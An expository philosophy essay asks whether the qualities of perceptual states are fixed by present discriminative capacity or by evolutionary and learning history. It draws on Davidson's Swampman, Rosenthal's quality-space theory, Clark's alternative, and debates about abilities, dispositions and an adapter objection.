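# Do mental qualities depend on past or present perceptual discrimination?

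## Mental qualities and the duplicate without a past

In the philosophy of perception, a mental quality is the property of a perceptual state by which one perceived colour, sound or smell differs from another. Seeing a ripe tomato and seeing a lime, for example, are perceptual states that differ in quality. Philosophers disagree about what determines a state's quality. On a present-capacity view, it depends only on what the perceiver can do now, chiefly on which things the perceiver can tell apart. On a historical view, it depends partly on what evolution or learning shaped the state to do.

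Ordinary people have both the capacities and the past, so they give little help in choosing between these views. The argument therefore depends on cases where one is present without the other. The best known is Swampman, an imaginary exact physical duplicate of a person that forms by chance and so has no evolutionary or learning history. Real cases include people who lose a sense or receive its signals by an unusual route, and neural networks that engineers train on images and then run on text alone.

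### Two shades of red

Suppose one paint card is crimson and another is very slightly closer to orange. Each card has its colour whether or not anyone is looking. When a person looks at the cards, each puts them into a visual state, and if they can see that the cards differ, the two states must differ too. In *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, David Rosenthal (2025) uses the term "mental quality" for what differs between the states.

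In *Rosenthal's Representationalism*, Berger and Brown distinguish "perceptible red", a property of the card, from "mental red", a property of the viewer's visual state. Seeing the card does not turn the state, or anything else in the viewer's head, crimson. The two properties usually occur together, but Rosenthal notes that a grey picture of a banana can put a viewer into a state with a yellow quality although nothing yellow is there.

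The perceptual role of mental qualities is to let a perceiver detect things and tell them apart. Rosenthal thinks this role is constitutive, meaning that it is part of what a quality is. The quality that occurs in seeing red is the property of the visual state that enables the viewer to pick out red things. Two cards that produced exactly the same quality would look alike, and no viewer could sort them by sight.

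Because mental qualities serve to tell things apart, it is natural to describe each one by its relations to the others. A quality space arranges qualities by how they differ, so orange lies nearer to red than to green. For colour, the space needs at least three dimensions: hue, saturation and brightness. Rosenthal would build it from just noticeable differences, the smallest differences between stimuli that a perceiver can reliably detect. This first produces a map of the stimuli, here the colours of cards. Rosenthal then takes it as a map of the perceiver's mental qualities too, arguing that stimuli a perceiver can tell apart must produce different qualities. Mental crimson is the quality whose place among the mental colours matches crimson's place among the colours of things.

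Byrne, in *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*, disputes that there are such qualities. If people could easily notice a mental red in themselves, Byrne argues, the word "red" would have one meaning for tomatoes and another for experiences, and it doesn't. Byrne treats the philosophers' phrase "red experience" as an idiom, like "red tape". People also say that an afterimage is exactly the same shade as a tomato, which would sound odd if "red" meant something different for each. Byrne concludes that the only red involved in seeing a tomato is the tomato's. The argument depends on the premise that mental qualities are easy to notice, which Rosenthal's account of consciousness does seem to need. A theorist who posited mental qualities only to explain how people discriminate would not need it. Even if Byrne is right, a version of the question about history remains, because something must determine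 whether a given visual state is a perception of crimson or of a neighbouring shade.

### Quality and consciousness

Everything said so far holds whether or not the viewer is conscious of seeing the cards. Many philosophers think this leaves out what is essential, because they hold that mental qualities are necessarily conscious and that an unconscious quality of red is therefore a contradiction.

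In *Qualities and Consciousness*, Rosenthal (2023) takes what he calls a "divide-and-conquer" approach, using separate theories to explain mental qualities and consciousness. Quality-space theory explains what makes a state's quality the quality it is. Higher-order thought theory explains what makes the state conscious. On this theory, a person is conscious of seeing crimson when they have a suitable thought that they are in that state. Without such a thought, the state can still occur with its quality and guide what the person does.

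Some of the evidence for the division comes from colours that are almost alike. In an experiment by Diana Raffman that Rosenthal describes, viewers saw pairs of neighbouring patches that were either identical or differed by too little for them to detect consciously. After judging a pair to be the same, viewers adjusted the hue of a disk to match it. Their settings roughly tracked the wavelengths of the patches, which suggests that their matching was sensitive to differences they had not consciously detected.

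A critic can attribute the finer matching to neural processing that is not mental. Rosenthal replies that the same processing could then explain conscious matching too, which would leave conscious qualities with no role. This reply depends on the assumption that conscious and unconscious matching work in the same way, which Raffman's result does not establish.

A change-blindness experiment by John Grimes gives further reason to distinguish mental quality from awareness of it. Grimes altered pictures while viewers' eyes were jumping from one point to another, when almost no signal from the retina reaches the visual cortex. In one case, 18 per cent of viewers failed to notice that a prominent object at the centre of the picture had changed from green to red. Because the light now reaching their eyes was red, Rosenthal infers that their visual states had a red quality while they still took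 themselves to be seeing green. In a later replication, some viewers who missed a change reported still seeing the earlier item. This supports the claim about what they were aware of, but the claim about the quality of their visual states is still inferred from the stimulus.

Whether a system has mental qualities is therefore a separate question from whether it is conscious of them, and this report treats the two separately. A reader who thinks that no quality can occur without consciousness can still take up the first by asking what makes a conscious quality crimson rather than scarlet.

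### Davidson's Swampman

The American philosopher Donald Davidson introduced the Swampman thought experiment in a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, published in 1987. Davidson is standing in a swamp near a dead tree when lightning strikes. The strike reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him made of different molecules. The replica moves exactly as Davidson did, and nobody can tell the difference. It leaves the swamp, appears to recognise Davidson's friends and seems to return their greetings in English. It moves into his house and seems to write articles on his own subject, radical interpretation, which is the problem of working out from scratch what a speaker means.

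Davidson still held that he and his replica, Swampman, would differ. The replica does not recognise Davidson's friends, because "it can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place." It cannot remember his house or know anyone's name. When it makes the sound "house", it does not mean what Davidson meant, because it never learned the word in a setting that could give the sound that meaning, or any meaning. Davidson concluded that the replica means nothing by its sounds and has no thoughts. In a footnote, he does not rule out thought in accidental or artificial creatures, but says that Swampman would first need time to build up dealings with the world.

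Davidson's Swampman story was part of an argument about meaning and self-knowledge. Hilary Putnam had imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where a different liquid looks and behaves like water. Two physically identical speakers, one on each planet, would mean different things by "water" because each learned the word from a different liquid. Davidson agreed, but wanted to show that people can still know their own thoughts without consulting evidence. He used Swampman to illustrate how much of meaning depends on the past. He didn't claim the example was original, and credited Stephen Stich with a very similar one.

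Davidson's discussion of Swampman covers recognition, memory, names, meaning and thought, but not colour experience. Elsewhere in the address, Davidson expressly sets aside sense data, the supposed raw material of experience. Readers who use Swampman to test theories of mental qualities are extending the case beyond Davidson's use of it, and they need a reason to expect his verdict to apply there too.

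Some items on the list plainly require a past. Nobody can recognise or remember something without having encountered it before. A being that first exists at noon cannot remember the morning at one minute past noon, however vivid its impressions. Telling things apart, however, requires no earlier encounter. Swampman has copies of Davidson's eyes and brain, so if someone shows him the two red cards, he will sort them as Davidson would have.

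Davidson's verdict that Swampman has no thoughts may not carry over to mental qualities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, plenty of philosophers accept that two physical replicas could differ in what their mental states refer to. But that is a claim about reference, and Rosenthal argues that mental qualities represent differently from concepts, by the match between a place in the space of qualities and a place in the space of stimuli. One could agree with Davidson that Swampman has no concept of a house and still think that Swampman has mental crimson. Many would reject even Davidson's verdict on thought. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* calls the intuition that Swampman has thoughts "very robust", and Jerry Fodor held that Swampman's present dispositions give him the same thoughts as Davidson.

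If Swampman has no thoughts, as Davidson concludes, then he has no thoughts about his own visual states, and on the higher-order thought theory none of those states is conscious. Yet he discriminates the cards, so on the quality-space account his states have their qualities. He would have mental crimson without being conscious of it. Berger and Brown would resist the first step, because on their reading of Rosenthal the thinker's internal states settle the content of a higher-order thought, and Swampman's internal states are the same as Davidson's. Either way, deciding whether Swampman is conscious does not settle whether he has mental qualities.

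### Three things "history" can mean

Swampman lacks a past in several respects. Davidson was troubled by its lack of a personal past, since it has learned nothing and met no one. Three years before Davidson's address, Ruth Millikan had described a similar accidental double and denied it beliefs, hopes and fears because it had no evolutionary history. Millikan's *On Swampkinds* compares the two passages and points out that they concern different defects.

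A perceiver's evolutionary history is the history of its species, in which natural selection favored some eyes and brains over others. Someone who thinks this history matters would say that a mental state has its quality partly because states of that type helped the perceiver's ancestors respond to things like ripe fruit or blood. A newborn child already has all of this history before it opens its eyes.

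Learning is an individual's own history, including the early tuning of the senses and later training, such as a printer's practice in judging inks. A newborn has almost none of this history. A machine that has learned to sort paint cards has such a history but no ancestors.

Causal contact with particular things is a narrower part of an individual's past. Millikan's example is a man's thoughts about his wife. She is part of what caused his disposition to think of her, and if a perfect double had been in her place all along, his thoughts would have been about the double. Millikan counts such contact, together with learning, as part of the individual's development. For colour it is better to keep the two apart, because they differ in how much they could plausibly matter. Suppose one child learns crimson from cherries and another from a velvet curtain. It would be strange to conclude from that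 alone that they now see crimson with different qualities, since mental crimson is not tied to a particular cherry in the way that a man's thought about his wife is tied to her.

The hardest part of Davidson's case to deny is that Swampman cannot recognise old friends. But that depends on past contact with particular things, which is the kind of history that has least to do with colour. A historical view of mental qualities has to appeal to evolution or learning instead.

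These histories can also fail one at a time. Millikan imagines a human being with normal ancestry whose neural connections all result from severe electric shocks rather than learning. A traveller secretly moved to Twin Earth has normal ancestry and normal learning, but past contact with the wrong liquid. Swampman lacks all of these histories, so even a confident verdict on him cannot show which kind of history matters.

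### Causing a quality and making it what it is

Nobody in this debate doubts that history causes human mental qualities. The human eye evolved, and early experience tunes the visual system behind it. Rosenthal, whose theory ties qualities to discrimination, accepts this. Each sense gives its own impressions of size and place, and he holds that very young children must learn to calibrate the spatial impressions of sight against those of touch. This learning explains how a perceiver came to have the qualities, but it does not follow that the learning is part of what makes them those qualities.

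The dispute is over the second claim. Davidson's sunburn example shows what it would take for that claim to be true. Two people have skin in exactly the same condition, red and sore, but the sun caused it in one and something else caused it in the other. Only the first is sunburned, because skin counts as sunburned only if the sun caused its condition. The sun therefore not only caused that person's condition but is also part of what makes it a sunburn. A doctor who examined both people without knowing how they had spent the day could not tell which one was sunburned.

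Proponents of present-capacity and historical views of mental qualities agree that a perceiver's past helped to produce their present physical state. On a present-capacity view, two perceivers who are physically identical now and in the same surroundings have visual states with the same quality, whatever their pasts. On a historical view, a difference in their pasts could make their visual states differ in quality, or leave one of them with no quality at all.

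Evidence about how human colour vision evolved or develops cannot by itself settle whether mental qualities depend on past or present discrimination, because it concerns how our history led to our present ability to discriminate colours. Testing the claim about mental qualities requires changing the history while holding the present ability fixed. This never happens exactly in nature, but it is stipulated in Davidson's thought experiment, where lightning creates a physical duplicate of a person that has no past.

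If Swampman is shown the two red cards a minute after the lightning, he says that they differ and hands over the crimson one on request. On a present-capacity view, his two visual states differ just as Davidson's would have, and one of them has the quality of mental crimson. On a historical view, he sorts the cards using states that function the same way but lack that quality, as skin can be red and sore without being sunburned. The historical theorist has to show that mental crimson, like sunburn, depends on having a particular cause, while the opponent will say that it is like the soreness, which is the same whatever caused it.

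## Fixing qualities by what a perceiver can discriminate now

Quality-space theory gives a reason to think that mental crimson is like soreness rather than sunburn. Judging that reason requires the details of how Rosenthal derives a space of stimuli from just noticeable differences, and then a space of mental qualities from the space of stimuli.

### Five red cards

Rosenthal defines a just noticeable difference for one individual at one time. Two stimuli differ by this amount if the individual can tell that they differ but would take them to be the same if they were physically any closer. People's answers vary from trial to trial, so psychologists count a person as discriminating two stimuli if they indicate a difference on at least a fixed share of trials, sometimes 50 per cent and sometimes more. The person need not be conscious of the difference. In a forced-choice test, for example,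 people have to pick an answer even when they feel they are guessing, and their guesses can be right far more often than they would be by chance.

Suppose Ana, a printer, takes the test with five red cards. Card 1 is crimson, and the later cards lean towards orange. Cards 3 and 4 carry different inks and reflect different mixtures of wavelengths. The experimenter shows Ana every pair many times and sets the threshold at 75 per cent. The invented figures below give the percentage of trials on which Ana indicates that the two cards differ.

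| | Card 2 | Card 3 | Card 4 | Card 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card 1 | 78 | 96 | 96 | 99 |
| Card 2 | | 76 | 76 | 95 |
| Card 3 | | | 5 | 77 |
| Card 4 | | | | 77 |

Ana cannot tell card 3 from card 4, and both compare the same way with every other card, so they share one place in the space. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. She can barely tell card 1 from card 2, so they are one just noticeable step apart. The same is true of card 2 and the shared place, and of the shared place and card 5. She can easily tell apart the cards in the remaining pairs, which are two or three steps from each other. The five cards therefore form a line three steps long, with four places on it.

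Adding cards that vary in brightness or saturation would turn the line into a space with more dimensions, because the new steps would not fit on the line. The space has a boundary where a further change makes a stimulus imperceptible. Rosenthal admits that mapping human colour vision this way would take far too long in practice. He offers the procedure as a theoretical account of what the complete space would contain.

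The same procedure should work for the other senses. Young, Keller and Rosenthal (2014), in *Quality-space theory in olfaction*, apply it to smell, where an experimenter could gradually alter the proportions of a mixture until a person noticed. They estimate that a thousand odorous molecules can be combined ten at a time into about 3 × 10²³ mixtures. Even if each mixture smelled the same as a trillion others, there would be about 300 billion distinguishable smells, compared with a few million colours. No one has mapped this space, and its dimensions would have to come from the test results rather than from the anatomy of the nose. Anatomy could mislead, as it would for temperature, which several types of receptor help to sense even though people's discriminations seem to fit on a single line from cold to hot.

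### From the cards to the mind

If, as Rosenthal argues, stimuli that Ana can discriminate must elicit different mental qualities, her four distinguishable places require four mental reds. Young and colleagues describe this as an inference to the best explanation. The experimenter posits the mental qualities to explain how Ana sorts the cards, without anyone inspecting the qualities directly.

In *A Theory of Sentience*, Austen Clark (2000) supports the inference by pointing out that sensory states lie on the path between the eye and the hand that picks up a card. If every state at some stage of that path is the same for two cards, later stages cannot recover information about how the cards differ.

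The inference is less secure when Ana sees two cards side by side. She might notice a difference because her visual system responds to the edge where they meet, even if each card alone would put her into the same state. The experimenter can show the cards one after the other, but then Ana might fail to tell them apart because she doesn't remember the first one accurately.

Even if the inference is sound, it shows only that Ana has at least four mental reds. Cards 3 and 4 might put her into different states whose difference never affects anything she does. Clark allows that such extra structure could exist but thinks it unparsimonious to suppose that it does. Rosenthal can rule it out, because he takes a mental quality to be the property that enables discrimination, so a difference that enables no discrimination is not a difference in quality. Berger makes the same commitment explicit in *A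 Defense of Holistic Representationalism*, where he holds that the space of stimuli determines some features of perceptual states and is not merely good evidence for the space of those states.

A sixth card, with ink midway between those of cards 1 and 2, raises a further difficulty. Ana may be unable to tell it from either, although she can tell cards 1 and 2 apart. If matching cards always elicited the same quality, cards 1 and 2 would elicit the same quality after all. Rosenthal responds by representing qualities as tiny regions of the space, which can overlap, rather than as points. The number of Ana's mental reds is then no longer perfectly sharp, which Rosenthal accepts because he sees no reason to demand sharper boundaries than discrimination itself has.

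### Why present discrimination?

Rosenthal argues for using discrimination mostly by arguing against introspection. Other theorists construct quality spaces from people's judgments about how similar their experiences are. An experimenter can show Ana the same card again but cannot ensure that it elicits the same quality, so her judgments about her experiences are hard to check. They also seem less reliable. In experiments that Rosenthal cites, people matched colours more slowly and less accurately when told to match the subjective look of the colours rather than the properties of the objects.

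Rosenthal adds that people describe what their experiences are like by mentioning things they perceive, such as the yellow of a canary or a lemon. He concludes that the role of mental qualities in perceiving is more basic than how they appear in consciousness. One could accept that mental qualities have this role in discrimination without accepting Rosenthal's account of how they appear in consciousness.

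None of this rules out a historical view, because a historical theorist can also say that perceptual role fixes mental qualities. The theorist would add that the relevant role is the one that evolution or learning selected the state to play, and could use Ana's results as evidence about that role.

Rosenthal's theory is a present-capacity view because of how he specifies the role. Testing, he writes, is "at bottom a matter of testing an individual at a time." People differ in what they can discriminate, and each person's ability varies with their physical and psychological circumstances. Rosenthal expects their repertoires of mental qualities to vary too, and thinks any objective method must reflect this. If practice enables Ana to tell the sixth card from card 1, she has gained a quality. She may lose it temporarily if she is tired next week and fails again to tell them apart.

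Many theories of perception refer to normal conditions, which could mean the conditions in which a sense evolved. Young and colleagues exclude this appeal to the past by relying only on the conditions that are optimal for the individual being tested, not on normal or typical ones. "Optimal" can have a historical meaning too. Berger notes that the philosopher Michael Tye explains optimal conditions by biological functions that natural selection or a similar process determines. But if the question is how finely Ana can discriminate, "optimal conditions" naturally means those in which she discriminates best.

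### Swampman takes the test

If Swampman takes Ana's test a minute after the lightning, he gives the answers that Davidson would have given. Those answers yield the same space of stimuli, from which Rosenthal's method derives the same mental qualities, so Swampman has the same mental reds that Davidson had.

He has this repertoire even before he sees the first card, because the space represents what he can discriminate, and he has that ability as soon as he exists. This is an inference from quality-space theory, and Rosenthal does not state it.

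The Swampman argument for the present-capacity view also assumes that discrimination determines mental qualities rather than just revealing them. A historical theorist can reply that Swampman's answers are misleading evidence of mental qualities, just as red, sore skin would misleadingly suggest sunburn if he had never been in the sun. To resist that reply, the present-capacity theorist has to defend the claim that discrimination determines mental qualities.

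Berger comes close to the question when he discusses an example from Adam Pautz. Maxwell is an ordinary human. Twin Maxwell lives on another planet, where his brain evolved and developed differently. Both look at a surface that people on Earth would call red, and each has an internal state that detects that surface property equally well. But Maxwell sorts the surface with orange chips, while Twin Maxwell sorts it with green ones. Pautz adds that Twin Maxwell's visual system has the biological function of detecting the property, so his response is not a malfunction. Berger concludes that the two have different colour experiences because they place the surface differently among the colours they can discriminate.

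If Berger is right, a shared function does not guarantee a shared quality. To show that Swampman has mental red, the present-capacity theorist also needs the claim that the same discriminations guarantee the same quality even when the functions differ. A theorist who thinks that both discrimination and history matter could agree about the Maxwells and still deny that Swampman has mental red. On Berger's general formula, a perceptual state represents a property if and only if its place in the space of states corresponds to the property's place in the space of stimuli. This formula covers Swampman and makes no reference to selection, but the Maxwell case alone does not show that selection should be left out.

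### What the qualities represent

If Swampman has mental crimson, a further question is whether it represents crimson. In *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, Berger and Rosenthal (2025) argue that a mental quality represents the stimulus property it enables the perceiver to discriminate. They also argue that there is no effective way to identify a mental quality apart from the property it helps someone perceive. They therefore reject a comparison with paint, which has a looser connection to what it represents. A painter can use the same red paint for a sunset in one picture and a coat in another, because the paint can be identified apart from what it depicts.

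In this explanation, mental qualities represent stimuli because of their role in discrimination. Berger and Brown quote Rosenthal's claim that this role is the only sound reason for taking mental qualities to represent stimuli. Swampman's state represents crimson because it enables him to pick crimson out, so he needs no earlier encounter with the color.

According to Berger and Rosenthal, a quality of red is accurate if and only if it results from a corresponding instance of red. Swampman's visual state meets this condition when light from a red card causes it. But suppose that Davidson was looking at a red leaf when the lightning struck. Swampman would begin with a copy of Davidson's visual state, caused by the lightning rather than the leaf. On this account, that first state would have a red quality but would not be accurate, even with the leaf in front of him. The cause of a state can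 therefore affect its accuracy without helping to determine its quality.

### Traces of history in the theory

The past has a role in Rosenthal's theory that a historical theorist might hope to use, most clearly in the early calibration of sight against touch. Vision registers size through boundaries between colours, while touch registers it through boundaries between pressures or textures. Rosenthal therefore requires separate tests for each sense, which yield one space for visible size and another for size perceived by touch.

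Calibration connects the two spaces, so that a cup looks as big as it feels. Someone with badly calibrated senses could still tell a larger cup from a smaller one by eye and get the usual results on tests of vision alone. If so, that person would have the usual qualities of visible size, but they would be poorly matched to those of touch. Swampman's senses are calibrated from the start because Davidson's were, so he never had to learn the calibration as Davidson did.

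Learning can also add qualities. Young and colleagues discuss a study in which people who could not smell an odorant became able to detect and discriminate it after repeated exposure. On quality-space theory, these people gained new olfactory qualities. But if a drug had given them the same ability overnight, their discrimination tests would have had the same results, and the quality space inferred from those results would have been the same. The exposure therefore explains how they acquired the qualities but is not part of what the qualities are.

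The theory also doesn't require an evolutionary past when it treats some discriminative ability as innate. Berger and Brown report Rosenthal's view that learning may adjust a quality space but some of it must be inborn. Their reason is that a creature must be able to tell things apart before it can learn concepts from what it perceives. Swampman meets that requirement despite having no evolutionary past.

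The historical theorist has a more promising argument from Rosenthal's account of conscious appearances. He says that to have a subjective appearance of red is for things to seem as they "characteristically" do when one perceives a red object. If that means how red things have usually seemed to this person in the past, Swampman has no conscious appearance of red when he first looks at a card.

But this reading would have the same result for everyone's first sight of red. Clark discusses Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a scientist who knows everything physical about colour vision but has lived in a black-and-white room. Before she leaves and sees something red, red things have never appeared any way to her. If past frequency were necessary, she could not have the appearance of red on that occasion, which is hard to believe. "Characteristically" more plausibly describes how red things would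 appear to someone with her present visual system. Even if the word did refer to the past, it would affect only how Swampman's states appear to him, since Rosenthal fixes the underlying qualities separately.

History might also affect judgments of accuracy that depend on a comparison group. Berger allows two standards of accuracy. The first compares Twin Maxwell's state with his own colour space, and by that standard he sees the surface accurately. The second compares it with the average colour space of a group, and if the group is human beings, he sees red as green. Biological criteria for species membership may help decide which group is relevant, so someone who thinks that species membership depends on ancestry could deny that the human standard applies to Swampman. But Berger's first standard would still apply to him, and his qualities would be the same whichever group he belonged to.

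### Clark's alternative

Clark agrees with Rosenthal that a quality's identity depends on its relations to other qualities, but disagrees about how to define a quality. Clark would define orange roughly as a reddish yellow that is as similar to red as to yellow, and more similar to either than to turquoise. Clark says the definition should "mention no stimuli."

How a stimulus looks depends partly on its surroundings. In a 1948 experiment, Hans Wallach projected discs of light, each surrounded by a brighter or dimmer ring. Two discs could appear the same grey even when one reflected up to ten times as much light as the other, as long as the ratio of the disc's light intensity to its ring's was the same for both.

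People also pick different chips when asked to choose a green that is neither yellowish nor bluish, though each person reliably picks the same chip again. One person's pure green may look bluish to someone else. But for each person, pure green lies between the bluish greens and the yellowish greens. Clark compares matching qualities across people to identifying the same bone in two skeletons. Thigh bones vary in shape from person to person, but they have corresponding positions in the body.

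Rosenthal criticises Clark for relying on subjective judgments of similarity. Orange is plainly more like red than green, but it is hard to judge whether red is more like turquoise or forest green. Rosenthal would decide by counting the just noticeable steps between stimuli. He reports Clark's objection that these steps vary in size, and replies that there is no better measure of similarity.

The criticism needs some qualification, because Clark excludes stimuli only from the definition of a quality. In *A Theory of Sentience*, experimenters still use matches and discriminations among stimuli to work out the ordering.

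Clark's view gives the same result for Swampman. Swampman's qualities resemble one another in the same ways as Davidson's, so each has the same place in the quality space and is the same quality. Clark and Rosenthal disagree when the stimuli change. Suppose a surgeon rewires a patient's visual system so that turquoise things now produce the state that orange things used to produce, while the similarities among the patient's qualities remain the same. Clark would call the quality "the same old orange", with new causes and perhaps new effects. Rosenthal appears committed to calling it mental turquoise, because it now enables the patient to pick out turquoise things. (Whether anyone could detect such a change depends partly on whether the quality space is symmetrical.) Despite the word "old", Clark's answer depends on the quality's present similarities to other qualities, just as Rosenthal's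 depends on the stimuli it now distinguishes.

### Losing the ability

If present discrimination determines mental qualities, a person who loses an ability to discriminate should also lose the corresponding qualities, which can seem wrong. Suppose that after a small stroke Ana can no longer tell card 1 from card 2. A historical theorist can say that card 1 still produces a state whose function is to indicate crimson, and that the state has begun to fail at that function. On quality-space theory, nothing seems left to distinguish the two mental reds.

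People sometimes seem to have lost an ability to discriminate when they just aren't using it. Jesse Prinz objected to Rosenthal's view on the grounds that people can see a single colour filling their whole visual field, with no other colour to compare it with. Berger replies that a quality space maps the states a person is disposed to have, not the states they are having now. So Ana does not lose her mental greens when she stares at a red wall or shuts her eyes.

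After the stroke, the experimenter would also have to test more than what Ana reports. If she says that cards 1 and 2 look identical but guesses which is which well above chance, Rosenthal can say that she still has both qualities and is no longer conscious of how they differ. The experimenter can conclude from the theory that the two cards now elicit the same quality only if every test, including forced choice and priming, fails to show that she discriminates between them.

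In that case Rosenthal would accept the loss. He already holds that a person's repertoire varies over time, and he can represent Ana's new, less precise quality by a larger region of the space. This seems tolerable when the two cards no longer have different effects on anything she does. It would be harder to accept if every small loss also changed all her other colour qualities. Prinz raised a related worry that different people might never have the same experience, because they almost never have exactly the same discriminative abilities. Berger answers that two spaces can be similar enough for their corresponding regions to count as alike for practical purposes. The same answer could apply to Ana before and after the stroke.

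Clark faces a more surprising version of the problem. He writes that a person who could not see green could not see red either. He bases this on the opponent-process theory of colour vision, which says that the visual system registers red and green as opposite directions on one axis, and yellow and blue as opposite directions on another. He thinks the theory rules out seeing red without being able to see green, though he admits that this seems possible. On his view, a patient who lost the ability to see green would also lose the ability to see red.

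Opponent processing may not settle the matter. It should also make a reddish green impossible, yet Young and colleagues cite experiments in which some viewers reported seeing reddish green when researchers held the image of adjacent red and green stripes steady on the retina. Young and colleagues take this to show that the early mechanisms of colour vision do not determine which qualities a person can have. But the viewers could see both red and green normally, so the result does not show that anyone could have one without the other. The possible dependence of red on green is less of a problem for Rosenthal, because in his 2025 account a shade depends on its barely distinguishable neighbours and not on every other colour in the space. Ana could lose her greens and keep her crimson, as long as she could still tell crimson from the reds around it.

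The two views differ again if Ana loses both eyes but the rest of her visual system is intact. She can no longer sort any cards. Clark can say that her mental colours are unchanged if the internal states that would produce them still resemble one another in the same ways. Rosenthal must first decide whether someone who lacks only working eyes still has the ability to discriminate colours.

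## What counts as a present capacity to discriminate

Whether Ana can still discriminate crimson from scarlet without her eyes depends on what "can" means. A present-capacity view could use the word in at least four ways, with different implications for which mental qualities she has.

### Four readings of "can"

On the exercise reading, Ana can discriminate two cards only while she is doing so. On the existing-organs reading, she can if she would tell them apart in good conditions with her eyes and brain as they are. Good conditions include daylight and open eyes but not surgery. The restored-organ reading also allows surgery, so she can discriminate the cards if she would tell them apart once someone replaced a missing transducer, meaning an organ or device that turns stimuli into internal signals. On the internal-order reading, her visual states only have to resemble and differ from one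 another in the same pattern as the colours do, whether or not anything connects her to the cards.

Four cases separate these readings. In the first, Ana closes her eyes. In the second, dense cataracts let through only a blur of light. In the third, surgeons have removed her eyes. In the last, her visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, is alive in a dish with no nerves leading in or out.

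| | Exercise | Existing organs | Restored organ | Internal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed eyes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dense cataracts | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Removed eyes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Isolated visual cortex | No | No | Unclear | Yes, if the order survives |

Berger's reply to Prinz already rules out the exercise reading, on which Ana would lose all her mental colours whenever she blinked.

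Ana's cataracts are a harder case for the existing-organs reading. The clouded lens is part of her eye, and brighter light will not help her, so she seems to have lost the capacity. But her retina still works, and one could treat the lens as an obstruction in front of it, much like an eyelid that won't open. It would be strange if her mental qualities depended on which description one preferred.

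The existing-organs reading fits Rosenthal's method best, since he finds out what people can discriminate by testing them. After the surgery Ana will fail every test, including forced choice, so on this reading she will have no mental colours, even though her brain may not have changed yet. Suppose she dreams of a crimson curtain that night. Rosenthal could reply that things can seem to her as they did when she saw crimson, even though she sees nothing. But he explains such appearances by the role of mental qualities in perception, and Ana no longer has the relevant quality, so he would have to explain the dream by a quality she used to have or by one she would have with working eyes.

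### Are eyes like racquets?

The distinction between general and specific abilities helps with the case of closed eyes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player. Standing at the service line with a ball and racquet, she has the specific ability to serve. Miles from a court and without a racquet, she has only the general ability. Similarly, Ana in a dark room has the general ability to discriminate reds but lacks the specific ability.

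Once Ana's eyes are gone, the comparison is less clear. If eyes are equipment, like a racquet, she keeps the general ability. But the entry also discusses a retired ski instructor who can no longer physically ski. The instructor may still know how to ski, and could teach others, but in an ordinary sense has lost the ability to ski. Ana has also lost her ability if her eyes are more like part of the instructor's body than like a racquet.

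The answer depends partly on what counts as the perceiver. Kadri Vihvelin calls an ability narrow if a person has it because of their internal constitution, and wide if it also depends on their surroundings. Ana's eyes belong to her constitution, so without them she lacks the narrow ability to discriminate colours. But a theorist who thinks that the brain is what has mental qualities can treat the eyes as part of the brain's surroundings and say that the brain has kept whatever narrow abilities it had.

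Vihvelin also suggests that someone who lacks a narrow ability now can still have the general ability, because they have the narrow one at most other times. A present-capacity theorist cannot use this suggestion for Ana, because those other times are in her past. Swamp-Ana, a Swampman-style duplicate of the eyeless Ana, has never had eyes, so the suggestion implies that she lacks the general ability Ana has, even though the two are physically identical.

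The theorist can instead define a general ability as having the specific ability across some range of possible circumstances, an approach the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. The restored-organ reading extends the range to circumstances in which Ana has working eyes. The range needs a limit, because most people would speak Finnish after enough lessons, but that doesn't mean they can speak it now. A reasonable limit is that Ana must be able to tell the cards apart as soon as the new eyes work, without learning how first.

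### Which part has the capacity?

As the encyclopedia uses the word, abilities relate agents to actions. A cortex in a dish is not an agent, so it has no abilities in this sense. It can still have dispositions, as a glass is disposed to break when struck.

In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis describes a perceiver and a disc that would cause a sensation of yellow in the perceiver if the two came together. We can say that the disc is disposed to affect the perceiver, that the perceiver is disposed to respond to the disc, or that the pair is disposed to respond when its parts meet. Lewis thinks the choice among these descriptions doesn't matter in simple cases. All three also apply to a cortex and a detached eye, but there the choice matters because the question is what the cortex can do on its own.

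A disposition is finkish if the conditions that should reveal it would also change it. Lewis notes that bringing the perceiver and the disc together might alter the dispositions of either. The same problem could affect a test that restores an organ. If attaching an eye made new connections grow in the cortex, the cortex might then discriminate colours without having been disposed to do so before.

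Lewis thought all dispositions are intrinsic, so exact duplicates must share them. In 2003, Jennifer McKitrick argued that some are extrinsic, meaning they depend partly on a thing's surroundings. For example, a house key seems to lose its power to open the front door when the owner changes the lock, even though the key hasn't changed. Park argues that McKitrick's definition and all six of her examples fail.

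If discriminating colours is an extrinsic disposition of the cortex, the cortex loses it when a surgeon cuts the nerves from the eyes. This is still a present-capacity view, because the capacity depends on what the cortex is connected to now, not on its past. Someone who thinks that every disposition is intrinsic can say that a key is still disposed to open locks of a certain shape after its own lock is replaced, and that the disconnected cortex is still disposed to enter different states when it receives different nerve signals.

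McKitrick could accept both of those claims, so the debate about extrinsic dispositions may matter less here. The main difficulty is that a disposition to respond to nerve signals is a disposition to respond to colours only if something turns each colour into a signal, and there are many ways to do that.

### The adapter objection

Suppose the isolated cortex can be in six different states. An engineer builds an adapter that detects a stimulus and puts the cortex into whichever state the engineer has assigned to that stimulus. One adapter assigns state 1 to red and state 4 to green, and another does the reverse. A third ignores light and assigns the six states to six smells. With any of these adapters, different stimuli produce different states, which later processes could use to tell the stimuli apart.

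The main objection to the restored-organ reading is that it makes the capacity to discriminate too easy to have. If "can discriminate" means "would discriminate with a suitable adapter", a cortex with enough states can discriminate almost anything. Such a capacity cannot explain why a state is mental red rather than mental green, or a colour quality rather than a smell quality.

Philosophers have raised a similar worry about computation. If we can match the physical states of a bucket of water to the steps of a program however we like, the bucket seems to run almost any program. One way to resist this conclusion is to require particular inputs and outputs. But on the restored-organ reading, we can't require particular inputs until we have specified which transducer is the right one.

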